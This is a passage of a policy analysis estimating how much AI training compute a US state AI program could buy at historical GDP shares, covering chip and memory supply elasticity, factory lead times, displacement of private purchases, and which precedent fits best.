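The biggest change is in how much a public program could add to private investment. At 0.4 percent of GDP, or $132 billion a year, a national project would add 18 percent to the four companies' combined investment. At NASA's peak share of GDP, it would add 36 percent. Matching the companies' spending would take about 2.2 percent of GDP, close to the share the Pentagon spent on weapons, research and construction in the 1980s.

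## Why more money buys less than proportionally more training compute

If everyone who buys AI hardware spent ten times as much, they would probably get less than twice as much hardware in the first year and three to five times as much in the fifth. The usual conversion from a share of GDP to FLOP assumes they would get ten times as much. Most of the difference comes from higher prices, because chip and memory makers can't expand production quickly. The money also has to pay for factories and power plants, and developers use only a fraction of their chips for the largest training run.

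### How rising prices reduce what a budget buys

The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity e is constant, the quantity sold is Q = k × p^e, where p is the price and k reflects the size of the industry. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), an economic model of AI and jobs, uses a supply curve of this form for computing power.

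1. Total spending is price times quantity, so S = p × Q = k × p^(1+e).
2. Solving for the price gives p = (S/k)^(1/(1+e)).
3. Putting that price back into the supply curve makes Q proportional to S^(e/(1+e)).

With an elasticity of 1, compute grows with the square root of spending, so ten times the money buys only about 3.2 times as much compute.

| Elasticity of supply | Price after a tenfold rise in spending | Computing bought |
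|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.4 | 5.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 3 | 1.8 times | 5.6 times |
| Unlimited | unchanged | 10 times |

S is all buyers' total spending, so a government that adds a modest sum to a large market gets better terms. Suppose private companies spend $475 billion a year on AI hardware, roughly the hardware part of the four largest companies' investment in 2026. A government then adds $106 billion, the hardware part of a budget of 0.4 percent of GDP. Total spending rises by 22 percent, and with an elasticity of 1, the price and the total quantity each rise by about 11 percent. The government gets 90 percent of the computing it expected. If the companies keep their budgets fixed, they get about 10 percent less than before, so nearly half of the government's computing is computing they would otherwise have bought.

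### The memory shortage of 2026

The market for memory chips shows how low the elasticity of supply can be over a single year. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that revenue from flash memory rose to about five times its earlier level in a year. Shipments, measured in bits, rose by 14 percent, so the average price per bit rose to about 4.4 times its earlier level. If the whole increase in shipments was a response to the price, the elasticity was about 0.09 (the logarithm of 1.14 divided by the logarithm of 4.4). At that elasticity, ten times the money buys about 1.2 times as much memory.

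This is a rough estimate. Manufacturers sold more of the expensive data center drives than a year before, so the price of an identical product rose less than the average price, and the true elasticity could be somewhat higher. But shipments normally grow even at constant prices, which would make the elasticity lower. In the latest quarter, shipments rose by 6 percent and the price per bit by about 16 percent, which implies an elasticity of 0.4.

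The price of DRAM, the memory that holds the data a processor is working on, rose just as steeply. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM once cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit and now costs about $2. The contract price of one common chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

AI companies probably got more than their share of the limited supply by outbidding other buyers. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20 percent, according to TechRadar. The supply of AI hardware can therefore be more elastic than the supply of memory as a whole, as long as there are other products to take capacity from. Little capacity is left to take for the most specialized parts. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor. They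 used a similar share of advanced packaging, the process that joins this memory to the processor, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor production.

The figures for 2025 seem to contradict this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the large cloud companies' capital expenditure grew by 70 percent that year, while the world's new AI computing capacity grew 2.7-fold. With the usual 30 percent yearly improvement in price-performance, 70 percent more money would have bought 2.2 times as much computing. Companies probably made up some of the remaining difference by shifting money from other equipment to AI chips.

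The computing that buyers got in 2025 grew faster than their spending because chips had improved and suppliers had decided earlier to build more capacity. A sudden budget increase does not speed up chip improvement or the building of capacity. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had already risen by about 30 percent for the year, a sign that demand had caught up with the capacity suppliers had planned.

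### How long new capacity takes

Elasticity is low at first because almost everything in the supply chain takes years to build.

| New capacity | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Advanced chip factory | Two to three years |
| Memory factory | Main new plants expected to start production in 2028 |
| AI data center in the United States | About two years from approval to running chips |
| Large new power supply | Three to five years |

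The chip factory figure comes from *Silicon ceiling*, which reports that TSMC's most advanced factories are already running at full capacity. The company's chief executive said "there are no shortcuts." This limit arrived earlier than Dean (2025) expected in *Compute Forecast*, where he thought it very unlikely that processor production would hold back AI chips before 2028. He expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit growth in chip production to about 65 percent a year through 2027, and processor factories to limit it to about 25 percent a year after that.

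A new factory also needs lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. It builds several dozen a year, and customers usually wait a year or more for delivery. A government that paid double could move to the front of the queue, but ASML would need time to build more machines.

Suppliers have also been cautious about expanding. According to *Silicon ceiling*, the five largest cloud companies have tripled their capital spending to more than $750 billion, while their hardware suppliers have raised theirs by only half. TSMC plans to invest about $55 billion in 2026, a third of its sales, down from around half in 2022. Chipmakers have good reason to be careful, since a factory finished just as a boom ends can lose money for years.

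In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, the stock of computing can grow by about half each year before expanding quickly adds significant cost. This extra cost rises with the fourth power of the pace, rather than the square that economists commonly assume, so expanding twice as fast multiplies it by roughly sixteen instead of four. These values are assumptions, and the world's AI computing tripled in 2025, much faster than that rate.

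Money can shorten some of the delays. OpenAI got the first phase of its Abilene data center running in thirteen months, little more than half the usual time, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They estimate that a year's delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, so an owner should be willing to pay double the normal price of electricity to open a year sooner. Local generators can get around a slow grid connection, but there is no similar way to avoid the wait for a chip factory.

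Existing contracts are another obstacle for a late buyer. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, reports that AI and cloud companies are signing three- to five-year agreements. The American manufacturer Micron has already committed more than 75 percent of its 2027 output and is now negotiating mostly for 2028, according to 鲍, in *美光电话会*. 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, reports that about half of all DRAM purchases also have contractual price caps. When demand rises, buyers without such contracts therefore face most of the price increase. A government that started a program in 2027 would be among them unless it took over private companies' contracts or used its legal powers to put its own orders first.

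### Paying for factories and power first

Chip buyers normally pay for factories over many years, through the price of each chip. A government in a hurry would have to pay for the factories in advance, as the United States did in World War II when it financed most new manufacturing plants. The first years of such a program could look like the Manhattan Project, which spent 73 percent of its money on plants.

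In 2024, Situational Awareness put the cost of one very large TSMC factory at around $20 billion. To make hundreds of millions of AI chips a year, TSMC would need dozens of these factories, and with memory and packaging plants the total could exceed $1 trillion. One trillion dollars is about 3 percent of US GDP, or 0.6 percent a year over five years, not counting spending on the chips themselves.

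Estimates of the cost of power vary more. The same essay estimated that 100 gigawatts of gas-fired plants would cost about $100 billion, a tenth of the price of the $1 trillion computing cluster they would supply. But Epoch AI estimated that the infrastructure to power a training run would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips by 2030. If so, a program that starts without spare power would have to spend about 29 cents of every dollar for chips and power on power alone.

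Paying for chip factories early reduces a program's computing only slightly in its first year. If the supply of chips is nearly fixed, spending the same money on chips would mostly raise their price. Spending it on factories adds to supply a few years later.

### Factories in Taiwan and South Korea

A government can require domestic companies to fill its orders first, but most of the factories an American AI program needs are abroad. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, whichever company designs them, according to Epoch AI. Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK hynix, took 67 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 21 percent for Micron, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

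Washington has a good deal of influence over Taiwan and South Korea, since both depend on American military support, and it can also offer higher prices. But both governments have their own plans for their most valuable industries, and their companies have other customers. China has even less control over these suppliers because American export controls restrict what they may sell to it.

More money also doesn't help when a necessary input is unavailable. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, distinguishes the effect of an input's price from the effect of losing the input. If an input makes up 1 percent of a product's cost, a 10 percent increase in its price raises the product's cost by only about 0.1 percent. Gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, is such an input, so even a large price increase would hardly matter. But if a manufacturer needs gallium and can't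 get any, it can't make the product.

The scarcest input also limits the value of the others. A calculator from a Stanford course sets the growth of computing equal to the slowest growth among chips, memory, energy and networks. By that rule, a program that doubled its supply of processors but obtained only 14 percent more memory could build only 14 percent more of the same servers. Engineers can redesign servers to use less of a scarce part, so the rule is too strict over several years, but it's a reasonable guide to the first year.

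### How much computing goes to one training run

Even a developer with plenty of chips needs some of them to test ideas, create training data and answer customers' questions, so it doesn't use them all to train its next model. The table gives Dean's 2025 forecast of how a leading AI company would divide its computing power at the end of 2027.

| Use | Share of the company's computing (percent) |
|---|---|
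| Research experiments | 35 |
| Training runs | 20 |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20 |
| Serving customers | 20 |
| Running AI research assistants | 5–10 |

He expected such a company to control 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing, so its training runs would use only 3 to 4 percent of the world total. In 2024, Epoch AI had estimated that a single run could use 26 percent of AI data center capacity, assuming that the largest company would hold 33 percent of that capacity and could temporarily use 80 percent of its share for training. Davidson's limit of a tenth lies between these estimates. A forecaster can therefore change the estimated size of the largest run about sevenfold by choosing a different share, without changing the budget.

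Known training runs have used only a small fraction of the available computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. Running for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, they could have performed 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP, around 110 times the compute xAI used to train Grok 4. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run about twelve times the size of Grok 4's if it had used them for nothing else.

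Serving customers takes more computing as AI use grows, and Fortune (2026) reports that it is replacing training as the main source of demand for AI chips. Customers' payments help fund the hardware, so a government that took the chips for a national training run would have to replace that revenue. Cutting back on experiments would probably do more harm, because a very large run depends on smaller tests.

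The leading developers have grown quickly partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share at 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025. In its illustration, if two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's supply triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. A government that pooled private companies' chips would increase its share sooner, but it could make this gain only once.

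### Higher pay for the same researchers

A larger research budget runs into a similar limit, because training a scientist takes even longer than building a factory. Most research spending goes to salaries. Using American wage surveys from the late 1960s to the 1990s, the economist Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that scientists and engineers earned significantly more when federal research spending increased. The effect was particularly strong in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

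Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research funding achieves could be 30 to 50 percent too high. In that case, between a quarter and a third of the apparent increase in research was really higher pay. Private companies also had to pay more for the same staff, so some probably did less research of their own.

Top AI researchers are already so scarce that Meta offered them enormous pay packages in 2025. In a program that spends 80 percent of its money on hardware, higher salaries would reduce training compute only slightly. They would do more harm to the research that determines how well the program uses its compute. Chipmakers would also have to pay more to hire engineers for new factories.

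### Why a state might get more for its money

Suppliers' profits are now so high that a government could press for much lower prices. Nvidia's profits exceeded half of its revenue in the quarter it reported in November 2026. If profit is half the price of a chip, limiting it to a tenth of the new price would make the chip 44 percent cheaper, and the same money would buy up to 1.8 times as many. Micron's gross margin, the part of revenue left after production costs, was 87 percent in its latest quarter, according to 鲍. Even on consumer memory it was 88 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Micron could sell its chips for about a quarter of the current price and still have a gross margin of 50 percent.

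A US law passed in April 1942 let the government reopen war contracts and recover profits it considered excessive. Officials often had to order new weapons before anyone knew what they would cost to make. The law let them agree to a high price, get production started and correct the price later. The same approach might suit AI chips, whose costs also fall as manufacturers gain experience.

When factories are full, a price limit saves money but doesn't increase the supply of chips, so a program gets more computing only if the government also puts itself ahead of other buyers. Price limits can also discourage expansion, though that risk looks small for now because suppliers earn much more than they invest. Micron, for example, has promised to return all of its excess cash to shareholders over time. But American officials could not as easily reopen contracts between Nvidia and its Asian suppliers,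 so much of the extra revenue from higher memory prices would still go to South Korea.

A government can also take over the risk that makes suppliers cautious. Customers already do this on a smaller scale. 鲍 reports that Micron has 26 long-term agreements under which customers must pay even if they no longer want the chips, and that these agreements have led it to spend more on new factories. A state could guarantee purchases for ten years or pay for the buildings itself. This would raise the elasticity of supply, but only after the factories opened.

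Heavy demand can also lead manufacturers to produce more with what they have. Ethan Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2024) used wartime records of American aircraft plants and found that larger military orders raised productivity, mainly in plants already close to capacity. Managers improved production methods, outsourced more work and reduced absenteeism.

Chip factories are now under the same kind of pressure, and packaging lines may have room for similar improvements. But an advanced chip factory already runs day and night with few workers, so better attendance would add little. Most of its gains would have to come from wasting fewer chips or getting more from each machine. The aircraft evidence supports some optimism about a program's later years, but it doesn't support expecting a surge in the first year.

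### A tenfold increase after one and five years

Epoch AI expects the world's AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. If governments and companies together raised this tenfold, it would reach the 10 percent of world output that Davidson allowed for chips. If the United States paid for all of it, it would spend about 30 percent of its GDP, close to the share it spent on its military in 1942.

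The table compares the hardware that the larger budget would buy with what the original budget would have bought in the same year. It assumes that 20% of the new total goes to factories and power. The first-year elasticities come from the memory market, while the fifth-year ones are assumptions about an industry that has had time to add capacity.

| Step | In the first year | In the fifth year |
|---|---|---|
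| Total spending | 10 times | 10 times |
| Spending on hardware | 8 times | 8 times |
| Elasticity of supply | 0.1 to 0.4 | 1 to 3 |
| Price of hardware | 4.4 to 6.6 times | 1.7 to 2.8 times |
| Hardware bought | 1.2 to 1.8 times | 2.8 to 4.8 times |

The effect on training would be even smaller in the first year, because much of the hardware in use would date from before the increase in spending. If the world's computing capacity would have tripled that year anyway, as it did in 2025, the extra purchases would make it only 1.1 to 1.5 times as large by the end of the year as it would otherwise have been. The largest training run would be larger by the same factor if its share of total capacity stayed the same.

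Limiting profits could direct up to 1.8 times as much of the hardware money to manufacturers, which would raise fifth-year purchases to between 3.8 and 7.4 times the original level. These are upper estimates because Nvidia receives only part of what buyers spend on hardware. Productivity gains like those in the aircraft plants could raise purchases further, but a war over Taiwan would make the calculation irrelevant.

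A single government that raised its own budget tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent of US GDP, would do much better. Assume again that private companies keep spending $475 billion a year on hardware and that a fifth of the larger budget goes to factories and power. If the government could buy at the market price, it would get about six times as much hardware in the first year and about seven times as much in the fifth. But total supply would grow by only 3 to 9 percent in the first year, so most of the government's extra chips would be ones that private companies would otherwise have bought, and those companies would get 20 to 25 percent less hardware than before.

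In the first year, a government that wanted a much larger training run would gain more by redirecting existing chips than by paying for new ones. Raising the largest run's share of the world's computing from 4 to 10 percent would make the run two and a half times as large, a bigger gain than the tenfold increase in world spending would produce in that year.

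## What each precedent would buy, and which one fits a state AI program

A state AI program that spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak could buy enough chips in one year for a training run about 100 times as large as the largest known one. Higher prices and other losses would reduce that multiple to about 18. A program that spent more than about 2.5 percent of GDP a year would exhaust the supply of chips before it spent its budget.

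### The price of computing in late 2026

Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, according to sales estimates from Epoch AI. Chip designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents that quarter, judging by the figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, so each one cost about $13,300. Before adjusting for inflation, the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 45 percent a year since 2023. If that growth continued through 2026, an H100-equivalent now costs about $9,200, and a dollar buys about 2.2 × 10^11 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic.

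The trend may not have held this year. Price-performance improves in spurts, when buyers move to a new generation of chips, and Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July, according to Epoch AI. If price-performance has not improved since the end of 2025, a dollar buys about 30 percent fewer chips than the calculations below assume.

Chip prices also leave out servers, networks and buildings, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out. The calculation here assumes that chips take half the budget, close to Berg and Ho's assumption. Their price-performance figure works out to about $45,000 per H100, when the chip alone cost $26,000, and they set aside another fifth of the budget for other costs. Half may be too generous, since Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the capacity of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI,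 or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. A program that paid that much per H100-equivalent would get little more than a third of the computing shown below.

### The Manhattan Project row in full

The table applies these prices to one year of purchases at the Manhattan Project's peak share.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | 0.4 percent of $33.06 trillion | $132 billion |
| Money for chips | Half of the budget | $66 billion |
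| Chips bought | $66 billion / $9,200 | 7.2 million H100-equivalents |
| Combined speed | 7.2 million × 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP per second |
| **Run before losses** | Speed × 8.64 million seconds (100 days) × 0.4 utilization | 4.9 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Chips left after paying for factories and power | 7.2 million × 0.8 | 5.76 million |
| Chips left after prices rise by 10 percent | 5.76 million / 1.1 | 5.2 million |
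| Chips working on the largest run | 5.2 million × 0.25 | 1.3 million |
| **Run after losses** | 1.3 million chips for 100 days at 0.4 utilization | 9 × 10^27 FLOP |

The price increase assumes that the elasticity of supply is 0.25, the middle of the first-year range, and that other buyers keep spending about $415 billion a year on chips. The last loss is the largest and the least certain. Dean forecast that a leading company would use 20 percent of its computing for training runs and another 20 percent to serve customers, so a program with no customers could use about a quarter of its computing for training. A government that stopped nearly all other work for 100 days could use 80 percent, which would make the run about three times as large.

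### What each share of GDP would buy

The next table repeats the calculation for each precedent. Duration is the number of years spending stayed at or above half its peak share, except for defense investment (weapons, research and construction), where the share is a ten-year average.

| Precedent | Share of GDP (percent) | Annual budget | Duration (years) | Run before losses (10^28 FLOP) | Run after losses (10^28 FLOP) | After losses, relative to Grok 4 |
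|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4 | $132 billion | about 3 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 18 times |
| Apollo | 0.4 | $132 billion | 6 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 18 times |
| Interstate highways | 0.4 | $132 billion | 15 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 18 times |
| Defense investment added in the 1980s | 1.0 | $331 billion | 10 | 12 | 2.0 | 40 times |
| Federal research at its 1964 peak | 1.86 | $615 billion | at least 35 | 23 | 3.2 | 63 times |
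| All defense investment, 1955 to 1964 | 3.7 | $1.2 trillion | 10 | 46 (more than world output) | 4.9 | 98 times |
| World War II | 43 | $14.2 trillion | 4 | 530 (more than world output) | 12 | 250 times |

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, the world would be producing about 45 million H100-equivalents a year by the end of 2026. At $9,200 each, these would cost about $415 billion. Servers and buildings would bring the total to about $830 billion, or 2.5 percent of US GDP. This is slightly below Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI capital expenditure, which is approaching 3 percent of US GDP.

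A budget matching federal research at its peak would therefore take about three-quarters of the AI chips the world makes in a year. Matching early Cold War defense investment would take about one and a half times that output, and matching World War II about seventeen times. A 100-day run on every AI chip made in a year would use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, and a budget beyond what those chips cost would not make the first year's run any larger. The after-loss column reflects the same limit, since the World War II budget is more than 100 times the Manhattan Project's but trains a model only about 14 times as large.

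Companies have probably already done larger training runs than Grok 4's, which is the largest with a published estimate. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and there is little data on private models released since early 2025. If the trend continued after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, companies are already training models with nearly ten times as much compute as Grok 4 used. In that case, a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would start with a run only about twice as large as the largest private one.

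A single private site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, already has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 1.3 million the state program's largest run would use. According to Epoch AI, Meta plans a site of 3.7 million by January 2028, enough for the run in the 1 percent row. The runs in the rows below it would have to be split among several sites or wait for larger ones, and a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build.

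The table gives the same result for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the highways because it covers one year of purchases, but over time the programs would differ a great deal. Suppose each program keeps its budget constant, its chips last four years, as Berg and Ho assumed, and price-performance improves by 49 percent a year after inflation. After three years, the program would own 4.7 times as much computing power as it bought in its first year. After six years, the length of Apollo's peak, it would own 18 times as much, even after retiring the chips from its first two years. Nobody can sensibly extend the trend over the fifteen years of the highway program.

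### Added and displaced spending

The historical shares measure what a government paid, not how much the country's total investment in the technology grew as a result. For the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the two amounts were almost the same, because no company was building atomic bombs or moon rockets for its own customers. But more than half of the interstate program replaced other road construction.

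AI is closer to the highways in this respect. In an Epoch AI dataset of AI supercomputers, companies owned about 40 percent of the computing power in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025. A government that entered this market with $132 billion would get 5.2 million H100-equivalents in the first year, but world output would rise by only about 1.1 million. The other 4.1 million, about four-fifths of the program's chips, would otherwise have gone to private buyers. By the fifth year, with an elasticity of 2, about two-thirds of the program's chips would come from added output.

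Whether displacement matters depends on what the government wants. Taking chips from advertising systems and chatbots is part of the plan if the goal is to build one very large model before a rival has it. But if the government wants the country to have more computing power, money that only displaces other buyers' purchases is wasted. Displacement would also leave customers unserved, since Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

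A state program could displace very little private investment if that investment were about to fall anyway. Amazon, Google and Meta already invest more than their operations bring in. If lenders became unwilling to cover the difference, state money could keep construction going, though most of it would go to buildings the companies had planned to pay for themselves.

A government could also use chips that already exist. According to Epoch AI, the five largest cloud companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. A tenth of that would be enough for the run in the Manhattan Project row. Anthropic agreed this year to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one, so it pays at most $50,000 a year per H100-equivalent. At that rate, renting 1.3 million of them for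 100 days would cost no more than $18 billion, or 0.05 percent of GDP.

That is about a seventh of the Manhattan Project's share. The comparison leaves out the experiments that must come before such a run, and companies with paying customers would not want to give up so many chips for three months. Still, the comparison shows that a program of 0.4 percent of GDP would spend mostly on research and a lasting stock of hardware, with only a small part going to one model. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling private computing under one organization would by itself bring very large training runs forward by about a year.

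### Six tests of fit

The Congressional Research Service compared earlier programs by funding, threat, customer and clarity of goal. It put particular weight on whether a government could turn the threat into a concrete goal, as when fear of Soviet dominance in space became a plan to land on the moon.

Three more tests matter for AI spending. The program's duration determines whether the right ceiling is a peak or an average share of GDP. The life of its assets determines how much it must spend to keep what it has. Commercial revenue determines whether private companies would pay for the same thing.

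| Test | Manhattan Project and Apollo | Interstate highways | Cold War defense | World War II | State AI program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A rival might get there first | Minor | A lasting rivalry with a great power | Great powers at war | Rivalry with China |
| Goal | One, with a clear finish | A network of fixed length | Staying ahead, with no finish | Victory | Disputed |
| Main user | Government | Drivers and freight companies | Government | Government | Companies, consumers and government |
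| Duration | 3 to 6 years near the peak | 15 years near the peak | Decades | 4 years | Open-ended |
| Life of main assets | One flight for rockets, longer for bomb plants | Decades | Often decades | Months for many munitions | About 4 to 6 years for chips, decades for buildings |
| Commercial revenue | None | Road users paid through fuel taxes | Almost none | Almost none | Large and growing |

Federal research in 1964 doesn't need its own column, because at least two-thirds of it went to defense and space.

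### The case for a bounded project, and the doubts about it

Supporters of a Manhattan Project for AI expect one breakthrough to matter more than everything after it. If the first country to build AI that outperforms human researchers gains a lead that nobody can close, a short and very expensive effort makes sense. A government could also control how advanced chips are made and assembled into huge clusters, which may be the hard part of building such an AI, as enriching uranium was for the bomb. The United States already restricts exports of these chips.

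Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, questioned the comparison in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, published the week the US-China Commission proposed its program in November 2024. He noticed that the commission's report of almost 800 pages seemed to mention AGI only in that recommendation, and he suspected the commission was testing the public's reaction. He also asked whether AGI would be a weapon at all. A "Manhattan Project for electricity" sounds odd, since armies depend on electricity and computers mostly to run the factories, supply lines and communications behind their weapons.

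Ball also doubted that AGI would need data centers costing $100 billion, because he expected the next generation of large models to disappoint. Events have gone against him on this point. The New Carlisle site cost $35 billion, and Meta plans a site for January 2028 with more than five times New Carlisle's capacity. But companies are building these sites without a national project, which reinforces his broader question about what the government would add.

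He also asked who would lead the project, whether it would merge competing labs, who would choose between their technical approaches, and whether foreign researchers could take part. The earlier programs suggest some answers. Contractors employed nine-tenths of Apollo's workers, and the army built several kinds of plant for bomb material because it didn't know which would work. The commission proposed multiyear contracts with leading AI and cloud companies, which would not require merging the labs. But funding several approaches costs more than funding one, and each would get a smaller share of the chips.

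The electricity comparison also suggests that a national AI project is not inevitable, even if AI becomes as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects. Explosives, steel and jet engines were vital to military power, but governments mostly bought them from private industry and kept only the last steps of production secret. A country with plenty of electricity and good engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers who understand them. If AI models are a raw material of this kind, the Pentagon can buy access to them and keep its own data and tools secret, while the industry stays open. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state controlled almost the whole supply chain.

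One reply is that an advanced AI model could be more like a finished weapon than a raw material. Someone who steals a model that can plan and carry out research needs little besides computers to use it, while someone who steals electricity still has to build the bomber. Another reply is that governments will want control of something this powerful, regardless of what happened with steel. They probably will, but control costs much less than ownership. A government can offer a company help with security in exchange for a say in its decisions, or threaten it with penalties, without spending close to 0.4 percent of GDP.

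Timing also counts against a national project. If officials recognize the danger only once an AI can do AI research by itself, several companies may already have the chips and knowledge to build such an AI, and there will be no time to construct new plants. But if very capable AI arrives years before AI that can improve itself, a government would have time to act.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo is weakest on the goal. Everyone could see whether a bomb had exploded or an astronaut had landed. The commission defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive domain, and added that it "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task." Equaling an ordinary person and surpassing the best expert are very different targets, and Congress would need to know which one it was paying for. A program with a specific test, such as designing a working drug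 or securing a power grid, would fit the two precedents better and might need far less money.

### The case for infrastructure

Like the interstates, data centers have many users, who pay to use them, and are useful before the whole program is complete. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A government that owned computing capacity could rent it out or tax its use, much as fuel taxes paid for the highways. On this view, the state should build what companies are slow to build, and 0.4 percent of GDP for fifteen years is a modest estimate.

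Taxes could not yet fund AI as easily as they funded roads. A tax to raise $132 billion a year would have had to take more than four times Anthropic's revenue at that rate, so it would need to cover much of the technology industry. Chips also lose value much faster than roads. If price-performance keeps improving by 49 percent a year, a new chip will do about five times as much per dollar as one bought four years earlier. A government that stopped paying for highways in 1973 still had the roads, but if it stopped buying chips, most of the ones it owned would soon be obsolete.

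The highways are a better precedent for power plants, transmission lines and the shells of data centers. These last for decades and any company can use them. Private investors may hesitate to build them for an industry that could shrink. A program limited to such assets would need a much smaller budget than one that also bought chips. It would also displace less private investment, as long as the government built capacity that companies were not already planning.

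### The case for wartime mobilization

If a government believed that AI was about to decide a war, it might treat the technology as the United States treated weapons in 1942. The American record does not rule out spending several percent of GDP in such an emergency.

World War II spending as a share of GDP is still the wrong benchmark for a state AI program. The government could spend 43 percent because car factories could make aircraft and because it could buy many different things. Advanced chips come from a few specialized plants, so if a state already buys the world's whole output for 2.5 percent of GDP, it can't train a larger model this year by spending 20 percent. Most of the extra money would have to go to new factories, or to soldiers and weapons unrelated to AI.

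Wartime priority powers are more relevant. The commission proposed giving AI equipment the Pentagon's highest priority rating, known as DX. According to Ball, this would put the government first in line for Nvidia's chips, capacity in existing American data centers, and electrical transformers, but officials could not seize private property. He describes the result as close to command and control of those resources. The US government can use such powers without a world war. It invoked the Defense Production Act, the law behind them, more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic.

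With a DX rating, the government could get the 1.3 million H100-equivalents for a large run from current production within weeks, when manufacturers are shipping several million each month. Most of the cost would fall on the companies whose orders were delayed, and it would not appear in the federal budget.

### The case for a lasting defense program

An AI rivalry with China has no obvious end. If both countries keep improving their models, the one that stops after its first success will fall behind, as the United States feared it would after the Soviet bomb test in 1949. The Pentagon replaces weapons as they age and as rivals improve, and a government would have to replace AI chips for the same reasons. Contractors would do most of the work, as they do now for weapons. The increase in defense investment during the 1980s shows that Congress will pay for an additional 1 percent of GDP over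 ten years without a major war.

The main objection to the defense precedent is that AI has many private customers. Almost nobody except governments buys missiles, so the Pentagon has to pay for the whole industry. AI companies already have over a billion users between them and invest several times what a 1 percent program would spend on chips. The Pentagon could buy access to commercial models, as it buys trucks and office software, for a small fraction of the cost of its own data centers. The precedent therefore applies only to AI that a government can't safely buy from companies, such as systems trained on secret data or models too dangerous to sell.

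A lasting program might also never gain enough support. The 1980s build-up relied on an established military with bases and suppliers in most states, and it came after decades of rivalry with the Soviet Union. A new AI agency would start without such a base of support, although data centers could create one.

Even so, defense investment fits a large state AI program better than the other precedents do. The two are similar in the threat they respond to, their duration, their lack of a set end point and their need to keep replacing equipment. They differ in their users and revenue, where the highways are a closer match. A ceiling of about 1 percent of GDP is therefore reasonable for a government that wants its own computing capacity and is prepared to maintain it, while 0.4 percent suits a short project with a testable goal. The higher figure depends on Congress renewing the money every year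 because, unlike the 1980s warships that served for decades after the build-up ended, a stock of AI chips would lose most of its value within about four years.
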